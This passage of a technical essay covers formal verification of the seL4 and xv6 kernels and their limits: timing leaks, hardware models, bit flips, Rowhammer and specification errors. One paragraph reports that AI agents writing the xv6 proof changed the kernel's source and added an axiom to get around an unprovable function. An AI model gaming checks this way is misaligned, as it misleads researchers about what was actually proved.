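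5. When n arrives, the check fails. The processor discards both reads, and V ignores the request.
6. A reads its 64 pieces of memory again and times each one. The slow one is number 37.

In practice other activity also disturbs the cache, so attackers repeat the measurement many times.

Every instruction in this attack does what the hardware model requires. After step 5, V's registers and memory are the same as if the processor had waited for n. The confidentiality theorem also holds. It compares two states, say s with the secret 37 and t with the secret 12, where s ≈ t for A because A cannot see V's memory. After V has handled the request, the states are s′ and t′, and A's registers and memory are still the same in both. So s′ ≈ t′ for A, as the theorem states. On the real machine, A's data is missing from cache slot 37 in one case and from slot 12 in the other, but the relation ≈ covers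 neither cache slots nor read times.

Proving V's code correct would not help, because the code is already correct. A malicious program can also leak secrets through the cache on purpose (Sison 2026, *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*). A Trojan with access to secrets can signal to a spy by choosing which parts of its own memory to touch, even if the two programs share no memory.

How much this matters for safety depends on the device. Spectre lets an attacker read data but not change it, so it does not directly threaten a controller that only has to keep a switch open until it receives a proper command. But if that command must contain a secret code, and the controller keeps a copy in memory to check it against, an attacker could steal the code and send a valid command. A strong link avoids this problem because the weapon does not store the pattern that unlocks it.

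### Time protection

Trustworthy Systems, the group at the University of New South Wales that maintains this line of research on seL4, has been working on a defence called time protection, which Ge and colleagues proposed in 2018. Time protection requires that any hardware state that can affect timing be either divided between security domains or reset whenever the kernel switches from one domain to another.

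The kernel can divide the larger caches, which sit outside the processor core, by giving each domain memory whose addresses map to different cache slots. This technique is called cache colouring. The caches inside the core, the TLB and the branch prediction tables are too small to divide this way, so the kernel must empty them at each switch. Emptying a cache takes longer if the previous program changed a lot of data, because the processor has to write the changes back to memory. A program could use that delay to send a message, so the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed, long enough for the worst case, before it starts the next program.

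In the Spectre example, when A ran again, its data would be gone from every slot in the core's own cache, whatever the secret was. In the larger caches, V's table would never have shared a slot with A's data.

Ge and colleagues built time protection for seL4 on x86 and Arm processors and measured its effect. Sison reports that it worked where hardware support was sufficient, but that none of the processors had enough support to close every leak. They had no instructions for emptying many components inside the core, and some of these components could not be switched off either. Kernel programmers can try to displace old data by loading new data over it, but Sison's group found that it could not verify this approach without knowing the exact rules each cache uses to evict data, which manufacturers are unlikely to reveal.

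Researchers at ETH Zürich therefore added an instruction called fence.t to CVA6, an open-source RISC-V core. The instruction clears all the state in the core that can affect timing, then waits until a set time. Because it is not obvious which state that includes, *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compares three versions of the instruction. One clears the components already known to leak, another clears a longer list that the researchers compiled by hand, and the third resets all of the core's microarchitectural state. The tests used an experimental, unverified version of seL4. Cheshire, a research platform based on CVA6, now has fence.t and a large cache that the kernel can divide into parts of different sizes and clear one part at a time.

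Proving time protection has taken longer. *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by OSes* (Sison, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) defines the property precisely and proves in Isabelle/HOL that a generic operating system model satisfies it. For seL4 itself, the group must show that the kernel touches only a domain's own addresses while serving that domain, because the kernel's accesses also leave traces in the cache.

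The existing refinement proof does not show that the C program stays within a given part of memory. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, asks how to prove this, given that a Haskell program with the same behaviour does stay within it. In the toy allocator, for example, an implementation that read another domain's memory and discarded the result would still refine its specification, because its results would be the same, but the read would change the cache.

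The group first planned to make the abstract specification check every address as the kernel used it. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) reports that this broke more than 685 steps of the existing proofs, in addition to those already repaired. The group now aims instead to prove the invariant that references in kernel objects never lead outside a fixed set of addresses. In June 2026 the proof for the abstract specification was in progress, and refinement to the C code was still to be done. At the seL4 Summit in September, Sison reported that the new approach had removed the main cause of the breakages. The group had also built one-way communication channels between time-protected domains but had yet to verify them.

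A version of seL4 with time protection runs on a research chip, but no finished proof covers it. When the proof is complete, it will depend on a new assumption, that fence.t resets everything in the core that affects timing.

### A proof that starts from the hardware

seL4's developers believe that more proof could remove their assumptions about assembly, boot code and hardware management. Other researchers had verified such code separately, and the difficulty was to combine everything in a single framework. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, did this for a different kernel. Theirs is xv6, a small Unix-like system for teaching, which Kaashoek helped write and which nobody designed with verification in mind. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions.

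Kaashoek and Zeldovich base their hardware model on a description of RISC-V processors written in a language called Sail. RISC-V International, which is responsible for the standard, has adopted that description. The model breaks each instruction into smaller steps, such as translating the address, fetching the instruction, executing it and checking for interrupts. They added models of shared memory, a disk controller, serial ports, an interrupt controller and power failures. Eight cores and all the devices run at the same time, and their steps can interleave in any order.

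The main theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel. If the machine boots with those bytes in memory, the kernel maintains its invariants in every execution, including those where the power fails at an arbitrary moment. The theorem also covers a few ordinary programs. For example, if a user types "echo hello world", the machine can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages.

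Because the theorem is about bytes, the compiler does not have to be trustworthy, and the proof has to follow whatever the compiler did. At one point the kernel divides a multiple δ of 360 by 360. GCC avoided the slow division instruction. It shifted δ right by three places, which divides it by 8, and multiplied the result by the inverse of 45 modulo 2⁶⁴:

δ / 360 = (δ / 8) × 45⁻¹ mod 2⁶⁴.

If δ = 720, then δ / 8 = 90 = 2 × 45, and multiplying by 45⁻¹ leaves 2. The proof had to show that this trick always gives the right answer.

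Nobody could examine every order in which eight cores and several devices might act. Kaashoek and Zeldovich instead used concurrent separation logic, in which each part of a proof may use a piece of memory only if it owns it. Suppose two cores each add 1 to a shared counter. The addition compiles to a load, an add and a store. If both cores load 5 before either stores, both will store 6, and one addition is lost. A lock at address l prevents this. It contains 0 when it is free and 1 when a core holds it. If P stands for ownership of the counter, the proof maintains this invariant:

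l contains 0 and the lock owns P, or l contains 1.

A core that changes l from 0 to 1 takes P and must return it before writing 0. Since there is only one P, no other core can access the counter in the meantime. The proof of the addition can therefore treat its three instructions as if the core were alone on the machine, and a general theorem guarantees that the separate proofs combine into one that holds for every interleaving.

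The same method handles DMA by treating the disk controller as another participant that can own memory. The driver gives the controller ownership of the buffer when it sends a request, and gets it back when the request is complete. A driver could make the disk overwrite the kernel's code only if it owned that code exclusively, which is impossible because the proof makes the code permanently read-only.

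The table compares the assumptions behind the two kernels.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly and boot code | assumed correct | proved |
| Compiler | checked in some configurations | no need to trust it |
| Use of caches and the TLB | assumed correct | proved against a model with a TLB and out-of-date instructions |
| The kernel's own address translation | proved from conditions chosen by hand | proved from the hardware model |
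| DMA | assumed absent or harmless | proved for one disk controller |
| Several cores | not covered | proved for one set of memory-ordering rules |
| Information leaks | proved absent between domains, except through timing | not covered |
| Real hardware matches the model | assumed | assumed, with some tests |

Kaashoek and Zeldovich completed the proof in 102 days, including the time to develop the framework. It has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or 240 for each line of the kernel. Tools generated about a fifth of the lines, and AI agents running in Claude Code wrote the rest. The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, half of them no longer than 13 words, and spent less than $3,000 on subscriptions, plus the cost of rented computers. Proofs about compiled bytes would be impractical to maintain by hand, because a small change to the source can move addresses throughout the kernel and break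 proofs everywhere. The researchers updated the proof 26 times for new versions of xv6, and each update typically took the agents 35 minutes.

The agents were good at finding proofs but poor at choosing abstractions, which the researchers had to supply. The researchers also had to watch for unwanted assumptions. When one agent could not prove a function that allocates files, it changed the kernel's source code, and on another attempt it added an axiom to get around the problem. The researchers caught both, and they found the axiom through an automatic report of everything the main theorem assumes. The function was impossible to prove correct because of a bug elsewhere in the kernel. Another theorem, about recovery from power failures, was worthless because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every reboot. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document,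 but the researchers had not read that far.

### Errors in the kernel and in the model

The work found ten bugs in the xv6 kernel and one in a user program. Two of the kernel bugs involve things that seL4's proofs assume.

A RISC-V processor may keep old instructions in its cache after the memory they came from has changed. xv6 did not clear this cache when it loaded a new program into memory that an earlier program had used, so the processor could run the earlier program's instructions. The other bug was in the boot code. RISC-V processors record which pages a program has used, and under the RISC-V standard they start in a mode where the kernel must help with this. QEMU, a software emulator, starts in a mode where the emulated hardware does it alone. xv6's developers had tested it only on QEMU, so they never noticed that the kernel had no code to help and did not switch the mode. On hardware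 that follows the standard, xv6 would have received requests that it could not handle.

The Sail hardware model also had a bug. When a core recorded that it had used a page, it wrote back the page-table entry without checking that the entry was still valid. If another core had just deleted the entry to free the page, the write would restore the entry. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the bug because they could not complete a proof about the TLB, and Sail's developers agreed that it was an error. When an agent converted the whole proof to Lean, another bug turned up in the tool that translates the Sail model into that language.

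Proof is good at exposing only one kind of error in a model. Let M be the set of behaviours that the model allows and H the set that the real hardware can produce. The theorem shows that every behaviour in M is acceptable. For this to apply to the real machine, H must be a subset of M:

H ⊆ M.

The proof may become impossible if the hardware model M includes behaviours that no real machine has, as with the page-table entry that came back, and someone will then investigate. Leaving real behaviour out of M only makes the proof easier, as happened with the instruction-cache bug. The first version of Kaashoek and Zeldovich's paper, from September 2026, used a model in which the instruction cache was never out of date. Failing to clear the cache makes no difference in that model, so no proof based on it could have exposed the bug.

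The only protection against such gaps is to compare the model with real machines. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote 77 short test programs that each leave their results in a 4-kilobyte page of memory. They ran the programs on QEMU, a StarFive VisionFive 2 board and a simulation of the CVA6 core. They then tried to prove that the model could produce each page of results they observed. When several cores raced to use the same memory, this meant finding an order of steps in the model that led to the same outcome.

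The tests revealed 35 discrepancies. Some were harmless, such as a register in which QEMU reports a feature that the model lacks. Others showed that the theorem had rested on false assumptions:

- The model's disk carried out requests in the order it received them, but QEMU's disk sometimes reordered them.
- In the model, a core always saw the latest value in memory, but QEMU could produce results in which a core had read an older one.
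- The StarFive board went on running old instructions after a program had overwritten them, until the program told it to clear its instruction cache.

The researchers changed the model to allow all of these behaviours and repaired the proofs, but they left at least one discrepancy. The Sail model's TLB has exactly 64 entries, each with a fixed position, so a new translation sometimes evicts an old one that QEMU would keep. In principle, a kernel could depend on these evictions and be correct in the model but not on the machine. xv6 takes the conservative approach of clearing the whole TLB both before and after it switches page tables.

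The 77 tests cover a small sample of what a computer can do, and some could not run on every system. The disk and serial-port tests ran only on QEMU, because the board and the CVA6 system have different devices. The board also follows an older version of the RISC-V standard and lacks some registers that xv6 uses. The model therefore most closely describes an emulated machine, and the theorem as it stands does not apply to the only physical computer in the tests.

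Judging whether the theorem means what it should also takes a lot of reading. Its statement depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions that Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote and about 21,000 lines of the Sail model, which is almost four times as many lines as the kernel. The proof removes the need to trust the kernel's code, but it requires trusting this longer description of the machine. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the Sail model is public and others use and correct it, while only the kernel's users would rely on its code.

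### What the xv6 theorem leaves out

The theorem limits what the machine may do but does not require it to do anything. A kernel that froze as soon as it started would satisfy the theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 on QEMU to confirm that it produces output, but they have not proved that every program continues to make progress. xv6 still halts deliberately when it runs out of certain resources, such as space for its records of open files. This may be acceptable in a device that only has to avoid doing certain things. It is a serious gap in a weapon, which must also work when the president orders it, or in a control loop that must respond in time.

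The xv6 theorem also leaves open whether one program can learn another's data. seL4's confidentiality theorem rules this out, except through timing. No kernel yet has a proof that models the hardware in as much detail as xv6's and covers information flow as thoroughly as seL4's.

The model also assumes that other cores see a core's writes in the order it made them. RISC-V's general rules don't guarantee this. If one core writes a message and then sets a flag, another core waiting for the flag may see it before the message is visible, unless the program includes an instruction that keeps the writes in order. If xv6 lacked such an instruction somewhere, the proof would not reveal it, but the kernel could fail on a processor that reorders writes in this way. The theorem therefore applies only to processors that keep writes in order.

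### Which assumptions can more proof remove?

Most of seL4's assumptions are about software, or about how software uses hardware. The xv6 proof shows that researchers can replace these with theorems about assembly, boot code, caches, the TLB, address translation and disk drivers that use DMA. They remain assumptions in seL4 because of the work needed to prove them, and AI agents have greatly reduced that work.

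Timing leaks are harder to rule out because doing so requires new hardware as well as new proofs. No theorem can close a leak if the processor has no way to clear the component responsible. An instruction such as fence.t makes it possible to prove that the kernel does its part, but the protection still depends on the chip carrying out the instruction as specified.

Engineers describe a processor's design in a formal language before they manufacture it, and they can prove that the design follows the instruction set. Kaashoek and Zeldovich cite a light-bulb controller whose proof extends down to a processor verified this way. That processor has a single core and no interrupts, page tables or DMA, so it could not run xv6 or seL4, and nobody has yet verified one that could. Outsiders usually cannot attempt such a proof for commercial processors, because the manufacturers keep their designs secret.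 They can only run tests, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did with the StarFive board.

A proof can cover a chip's design but not the physical chip. Engineers have to check whether the factory made the chip as designed, whether someone altered it in transit, and whether its transistors still switch correctly at a given temperature and voltage. They do this as they would for a strong link, by inspection, testing and knowledge of the materials.

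## Does a proof still hold in a fire, a crash or a burst of radiation?

A strong link has to stay safe after the aircraft around it has crashed and burned. seL4's proof assumes that the hardware stays within its operating conditions, so it does not cover even a single bit flipped by a cosmic ray. seL4's developers point out that conventional tests do not help against cosmic rays either. The most serious objection to comparing seL4 with a strong link is that the strong link's safety claim covers exactly the conditions that seL4's proof leaves out.

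The objection applies to verification in general. Sandia National Laboratories' *Leveraging Formal Methods and Confronting Complexity for Digital System Reliability and Security* (2011) explains that a model of digital logic is very accurate as long as the circuit behaves digitally and its inputs stay in their expected range. An extreme environment can break both conditions.

Hardware also fails in ordinary conditions. A high-energy particle can flip a stored bit without damaging the chip. In *Fault Tolerance Through Redundant Execution on COTS Multicores* (2019), Shen, Heiser and Elphinstone cite a study of a million consumer PCs. Over 30 days of processor time, about 1 in 190 had a processor failure and 1 in 1,700 had a one-bit memory error. Most such faults are harmless, but the rates are far above the one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime that the Walske limits allow for a premature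 detonation in normal conditions.

### One flipped bit

Suppose seL4 runs two programs on a 64-bit RISC-V processor. Program B controls a safety switch and keeps the switch's intended position in a page of memory. Program A displays the position, so it may read the page but not change it. A's page table contains a 64-bit entry for this page. Bits 10 to 53 of the entry give the page's location, and the lowest eight bits, which include A's permissions, are

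11010011.

Counting from the right and starting at 0, bit 1 permits reading and bit 2 permits writing. Bit 2 is 0, so if A tries to write to the page, the processor refuses and calls the kernel. Now a particle strikes the memory chip and flips bit 2:

11010111.

The next time the processor loads this entry, it will let A write to the page. If A has a bug or an attacker controls it, A can replace "open" with "closed", and B will close the switch. The kernel cannot prevent this, even though its code is correct, because the processor checks permissions by itself and calls the kernel only when it refuses an access.

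Under the integrity theorem, B's page can change while A is running only if the security policy allows A to change it. Here the page changed although the policy did not allow it. The theorem is still true of the hardware model, in which a page-table entry never changes by itself. But the proof depends on the invariant that page tables give programs no more access than their capabilities do. Once a bit flip has broken this invariant, the proof guarantees nothing about any later state.

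A bit flip is more likely to change the page's location than the permission bit, because the location takes up more bits. With one gigabyte of memory, each entry uses 18 bits to select one of 262,144 pages. If any of these bits flips in an entry that permits writing, the program can write to a different page, which may belong to another program or to the kernel.

According to Armstrong, in *Formal Methods in PSAAP IV*, a typical weapon controller runs at 5 to 10 megahertz and has no memory management unit, the hardware that uses page tables. A bit flip therefore can't corrupt a page table, but it could still change the variable that records whether a switch may close.

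### Running several copies of seL4

In *Increasing the Trustworthiness of Commodity Hardware Through Software*, Elphinstone and Shen saw such faults as a barrier to running safety-critical and security-critical software together on one ordinary computer. With Heiser, they developed a defence called redundant co-execution, which runs two or three copies of the whole system, including the kernel and drivers, on separate cores of one processor, each with its own part of memory. The machine has only one network card, so a primary copy reads the card's data and shares it with the other copies.

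The copies synchronise when they enter the kernel. Comparing all their memory would take too long, so each copy keeps a short signature containing a count of events and a checksum of its important changes. If there are only two copies and they disagree, the system must stop because it cannot determine which is right. With three copies, it can usually remove the one that disagrees and continue. The system also treats a copy's failure to arrive in time as an error.

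Shen and colleagues tested this by running a database server and flipping random bits in memory until an error occurred, then restarting and repeating. On an unprotected x86 machine, about 60,000 flips caused 2,297 errors, so about 96% had no visible effect. In another test, they flipped bits in the saved registers of a program that computes checksums. They had no suitable radiation source, so they also ran an Arm board 9% above its maximum speed, which makes its circuits unreliable. The table shows how many errors led to a crash or wrong output before the system caught them.

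| Test | One copy | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory flips, x86 | 2,297 of 2,297 | 19 of 2,340 | 22 of 2,340 |
| Memory flips, Arm | 1,000 of 1,000 | 4 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 |
| Memory flips, Arm, network output not compared | – | 394 of 1,000 | 309 of 1,000 |
| Register flips, x86 | 2,500 of 2,500 | 0 of 2,500 | – |
| Excess speed, Arm | 1,000 of 1,000 | 25 of 1,000 | 24 of 1,000 |

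Redundancy caught most errors when the copies compared signatures that included network output. When the researchers omitted it, the system missed about a third of the errors.

On correct hardware, seL4's proof rules out processor exceptions triggered by the kernel's own code, but the replicated systems in the x86 test had eight. The researchers examined three and found that bit flips had corrupted the kernel's instructions in two. The kernel halts on such an exception, so the researchers counted these errors as caught.

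The best result for memory flips, one missed error in a thousand, is not comparable to the failure rate that weapon designers require of each safety subsystem, although the numbers are the same. Most of the missed errors were wrong answers from a database, which would be harmless in a weapon. But random single flips are much milder than a fire. Running the board too fast is probably closer to an accident, because it tends to cause several faults in the same circuits within a short time. Shen and colleagues concede that their method assumes most of the hardware still works. The copies also share one chip, so a fire or a crushing blow would reach all of them.

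Redundancy costs little but slows the system. The board cost about $200, against some $200,000 for a widely used radiation-hardened processor that tolerates harsher temperatures and radiation. With the default settings, the server lost between a fifth and a little over half of its throughput. The modified kernel was a research prototype without its own proof. Heiser wrote in *Can seL4 reduce the cost of satellites?* (2019), on the blog microkerneldude, that ideally someone should verify it. Trustworthy Systems' *Trustworthy COTS Hardware* lists the project as concluded unless a company takes an interest.

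Even a single copy of seL4 may cope with faults somewhat better than a conventional kernel. In an experiment described in *Evaluating the Impact of Hardware Faults on Program Execution in a Microkernel Environment* (2022), researchers used a debugger to flip bits at random moments while benchmark programs ran on seL4 and Linux. They found that seL4 had fewer silent data corruptions, which are wrong results with no sign of a fault.

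### When software causes the flips

Main memory stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory controller rewrites every row of cells about every 64 milliseconds. To read one cell, the controller must activate its whole row, which slightly speeds up the leakage in nearby rows. Berger and Naseredini (2026), in *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*, explain that a program can flip a bit in a neighbouring row by activating one row often enough between two rewrites. Researchers demonstrated this effect, called Rowhammer, in 2014. Flipping a bit took more than 100,000 activations on older chips but takes only tens of thousands on modern ones, because manufacturers now pack the cells more tightly.

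A malicious program on seL4 could hammer memory by repeatedly reading its own pages, which its capabilities permit. If one of the kernel's page tables lay in a neighbouring row, those reads could cause the bit flip that a stray particle caused in the earlier example. Unlike Spectre, which lets an attacker read secrets, Rowhammer can change data, so it threatens integrity too.

Attackers have kept finding ways around the defences manufacturers have added. *Phoenix*, an attack from ETH Zürich and Google, flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 memory devices tested and gave full control of a computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. AMD has since slowed DDR5 memory on its processors as a precaution, although Antipov (2026), in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*, reports no real incidents so far.

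An attacker has little opportunity to mount a Rowhammer attack on a weapon controller that runs only its maker's code. The attack matters more for a machine that relies on seL4 to isolate untrusted programs.

### Putting accidents into the model

Researchers at Sandia have tried to extend proof to damaged hardware. Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues (2017), in *Tools for Simple Yet Very High Consequence Controls*, describe the method:

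1. Engineers simulate the damaged part of a circuit as analog electronics, with continuous voltages, and the rest as digital logic. The simulation shows the "digital imprint" of the damage, for instance which bits a burst of radiation flips.
2. They add these flips to the formal model of the controller as events that may happen.
3. A model checker, a program that searches all the states a model can reach, determines whether the safety property still holds.

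The property need not be the full specification. Mayo, Armstrong and Hulette, in *Leveraging abstraction to establish out-of-nominal safety properties*, require only that a damaged system fail safely, as the Walske limits do for abnormal environments. They illustrate this with a turnstile controller, but the argument is general. Let F₁, F₂ and so on be the sets of behaviours that different kinds of damage can produce, and let S be the set of safe behaviours. The engineer looks for a simpler description A such that

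Fᵢ ⊆ A for every i, and A ⊆ S.

Every damaged version of the device is then safe, and the engineer has to prove A ⊆ S only once.

Suppose a controller stores the permission to close a switch in three bits. It closes the switch only if they are 111, and 000 means no permission. If the model allows one flip, the controller can get from 000 to 100, 010 or 001, all of which are safe. Three flips would reach 111. If the controller also resets any value other than 111 to 000 every millisecond, all three flips must happen between two resets. A model checker can confirm this reasoning, but it can't determine whether a fire would ever cause three such flips. A short circuit that connected all three bits to the power supply would set them all to 1 at once.

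Sandia is better placed than most to study that question because it designs and manufactures its own processors. Engineers who buy commercial chips usually don't know the circuits well enough to simulate them.

Ordinary proofs already cover some faults. Mayo gives the example of a broken sensor that sends random readings. If the safety proof never relied on the readings being right, it still holds. The same reasoning applies to part of seL4. Its original proof allows a running program to change any user memory in any way, so it also covers a bit flip there. The affected program may fail, but the kernel will still behave correctly. The flip in the page-table entry is more dangerous because it changes the kernel's own data.

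### Neither 0 nor 1

A model with bit flips still assumes that every signal is either 0 or 1. A damaged wire can carry any voltage in between, and the receiving circuit has to read it as one or the other. Mayo applies the result that no device can be guaranteed to turn a continuous input into a discrete decision within a fixed time. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport called this Buridan's principle, after the donkey that starves midway between two piles of hay because it cannot choose.

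Let f(v) be the state of the circuit a fixed time after it receives voltage v, with 0 meaning "no" and 1 meaning "yes". As far as anyone knows, physical processes depend continuously on their starting conditions, so f is continuous. If f(0) = 0 and f(5) = 1, there must be some voltage between 0 and 5 for which

f(v) = ½.

A designer can make the range of such voltages very narrow, but cannot eliminate it. Random noise does not help, because it can push the circuit into the undecided range as easily as out of it.

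Mayo's example of a system that tolerates indecision is a thermostat. Once per unit of time, it compares the temperature T, measured above that of the surroundings, with a threshold T\*. It should supply a heat pulse H if T is below the threshold and nothing if T is above it. Within a margin ε of the threshold, it may supply any fraction of the pulse. Between decisions, the object cools by a factor of e^(−α). The temperature stays between A and B forever, provided it starts there and

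A ≤ H / (e^α − 1), A ≤ (T\* − ε)e^(−α), and B ≥ T\* + ε + H.

With T\* = 20, ε = 1, H = 10 and e^(−α) = 0.8, the coldest case is an object at 19 degrees that receives no heat and cools to 19 × 0.8 = 15.2. The hottest is an object at 21 degrees that receives a full pulse and reaches 31. The temperature therefore stays between 15.2 and 31, whatever the thermostat does near the threshold. Mayo's group proved the general result in Coq.

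The thermostat works because both decisions are acceptable near the threshold, and so is anything between them. This isn't true of a decision to arm a weapon. Buridan's principle also applies to mechanical switches, but their designers can make the intermediate position safe. If the contacts meet only at the end of the switch's travel, a switch that stops halfway is still open.

### Are designs made for proof more robust?

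No engineer can list every fault an accident might cause. Mayo, Armstrong and Hulette suggest that this may matter less for systems designed for formal proof, because the restrictions that make a design easy to analyse could also stop unforeseen faults from spreading.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the idea with Boolean networks, in which each node is 0 or 1 and computes its next value from the nodes connected to it. They searched random 20-node networks for ones that could correctly add two one-bit numbers in 20 steps. Then they introduced errors into 1% of the updates, an average of four errors per run (20 × 20 × 0.01). A network whose nodes had 1.5 inputs on average got an average of 0.10 of its two output bits wrong. One with 2.5 inputs per node got 0.73 wrong, not much better than the 1.0 expected from coin tosses.

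Suppose the nodes of a random network have k inputs on average. Each node then also feeds k others on average. If a node's rule is random, changing one of its inputs changes its next value half the time. One wrong bit therefore causes about k/2 wrong bits at the next step, and after t steps the expected number is roughly

(k/2)^t.

After ten steps, this is 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06 for k = 1.5, so most errors have died out. For k = 2.5 it is 1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9, almost half the network. A model checker confirmed that a single error at any step could corrupt the answer of the more connected network, while the other recovered from any error before the last 5 of its 20 steps.

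This is good evidence that fewer connections make a network more robust, but only indirect evidence about proof, because the researchers did not design either network to be easy to verify. Mayo, Armstrong and Hulette acknowledge in *Digital system robustness via design constraints* that their broader claim is "necessarily a qualitative one". Mayo also cites a 2009 survey by Woodcock and colleagues as evidence that programs have fewer faults when developers start from a formal model, even if they never verify the result. But that evidence concerns programming errors, which may not behave like damage from heat or radiation.

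seL4 is an ambiguous case because its designers planned for a proof, but the kernel's parts depend heavily on one another, the property that made errors spread in the Boolean networks. According to 2011 slides from Sandia National Laboratories, systems adapted to resist one set of disturbances can also become more fragile to others.

### Defences and what they assume

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each word of data, which typically let it repair one wrong bit and detect two. It would have repaired the page-table entry in the example. But one particle can upset several cells in a modern chip, and Shen and colleagues cite rates of up to 20 undetected failures per billion hours for each memory chip. At the highest of those rates, a chip that runs continuously for ten years has about a 1 in 570 chance of an undetected failure. Error-correcting memory also doesn't correct mistakes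 that the processor makes while calculating.

Error correction does not reliably stop Rowhammer either. *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) reports that Nvidia spent a year recommending it as the defense against attacks on its graphics cards. An attack called GPUThor then defeated it on one of Nvidia's workstation cards and gained full control of the host computer, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

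Lockstep processors can catch calculation errors. Two processors execute the same instructions at the same time, and a separate circuit compares their results. This works if the comparison circuit is sound and the damage doesn't affect both processors in the same way. Radiation usually won't affect both in the same way because particles strike at random, but fire may, since it heats both.

A proof can also include faults. In ordinary logic, reading memory returns a value and changes nothing. Berger and Naseredini instead let each read produce a probability distribution over values and new states of memory:

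read: location × memory → Dist(value × memory).

If a program sets x to 1 and then adds 1 to y forever, and x and y are in adjacent rows of memory, the constant access to y may eventually flip a bit of x. This effect is called Rowhammer. If access to a row can disturb rows up to two away, leaving two empty rows between x and y prevents it. Berger and Naseredini proved in Lean that such spacing makes a program behave exactly as it would without Rowhammer, with probability 1, however likely flips are within the disturbed rows. The program must also keep its own variables apart and touch no memory outside the protected layout.

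Their theorem covers a small idealised language, and extending it to a kernel would take much more work. It also assumes that engineers know how far the disturbance reaches, which they can only estimate by experiment. The Half-Double attack has flipped bits beyond the adjacent rows, so a layout with a single empty row might have satisfied a theorem and still failed on a real chip.

A designer can accept that the chip will fail and make that failure harmless. For example, a spring might hold a switch open unless the controller supplies power to close it. A dead or melted chip would then leave the switch open. This assumes that nothing else can supply the power, as a loose wire could with the older ready/safe switches.

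An accident is less likely to close the switch if the switch requires a complicated signal instead of simple power. A random sequence of 20 long and short pulses has about a one in a million chance (1 in 2²⁰) of matching a given pattern. This calculation does not apply if the controller contains code that produces the pattern, because one flipped bit could send the processor to that code. The strong link's designers therefore keep the pattern out of the weapon.

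Each of these defences reduces one risk by relying on another assumption about the hardware. That alone does not make software worse than a mechanism, because a strong link also relies on physical assumptions, such as its parts holding their position until the weak link has melted. Engineers test such assumptions by burning and crushing real switches, and they could test controllers the same way.

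Engineers would learn less from destroying a controller than from destroying a strong link. A strong link has a few critical parameters, such as the strength and melting points of its parts, so burning one gives useful evidence about the next. A controller's boot image can take up 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits. If the controller stays safe after a fire flips some of them, that is little evidence about what another combination would do. Sandia's method could make such tests more informative, because the model checker would cover the combinations and engineers would burn chips only to check that the fault model includes what fire does. Armstrong lists the behaviour of systems "where digital logic meets analog/continuous physics" among the problems that need research.

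## How do we know the specification asks for the right thing?

Suppose that nothing has damaged the chip, the hardware model is accurate, and the program does exactly what its specification requires. The device can still cause an accident if the specification requires the wrong thing. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, gives the example of a program that must split a number C into two factors. Its specification is:

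given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C.

A programmer proves that a program meets a specification requiring it to return two integers, A and B, whose product is the input. The programmer then runs it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, but it returns 1 and 14. The proof is correct, and this output meets the specification because 1 × 14 = 14, but the programmer forgot to rule out trivial answers. Requiring that neither A nor B be 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the program could then return −1 and −14.

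With a proof, people must trust the specification instead of the program, which helps if the specification is easier to judge. seL4's abstract specification is easier to judge than its C code mainly because it leaves out most of the data structures and algorithms, and because people can prove further theorems about it. It doesn't save much reading, since in 2009 it was more than half as long as the code.

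### How people check a specification

The obvious method is to read it, but this is slow even for experts. According to *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. Readers are also better at spotting a wrong line than a missing one.

Suppose the toy allocator's specification requires only that the returned page was free, because the author forgot to add that the page must then leave the set of free pages. An implementation that never clears the page's bit would meet this specification and would give the same page to two programs.

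One way to find an omission in a specification is to try to prove something that should follow from it, such as that two allocations in a row never return the same page. The proof will fail if the specification leaves out a requirement that the property depends on. Proving seL4's security theorems tested its specification in this way, as well as establishing the security properties themselves.

But a theorem can also have gaps. When the seL4 group published its confidentiality proof, it warned that the proof did not cover leaks through parts of the processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month after the group wrote this warning, Anna Lyons found such a leak on the type of Arm processor the proof was for. The processor keeps a record of a program's exclusive access to memory, and the kernel did not clear it when switching programs, so one program could have used it to signal to another.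 The proof's model of the processor left out this record because the kernel did not use it. Researchers then proved a confidentiality property of a much more detailed Arm model to look for other state that the kernel had to clear.

Murray and van Oorschot also point out that the confidentiality theorem applied only to systems that don't deliver device interrupts to programs. Drivers on such systems have to check their devices repeatedly for events. An engineer who wanted only to isolate memory, and didn't care about leaks through interrupts, still had to accept this restriction or do without the theorem.

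Another way to check a specification is to run it. seL4's designers could try out programs on their Haskell prototype before they wrote the kernel in C. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) does this for Paxos, a method for getting several computers to agree on a sequence of operations. It translates experts' pseudocode almost exactly into an executable language, which leaves less room for misunderstanding between the experts and the people who formalise their work.

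Engineers can also test the specification by deliberately breaking the program. In the toy allocator, they would delete the line that clears the bit and repeat the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the specification is too weak.

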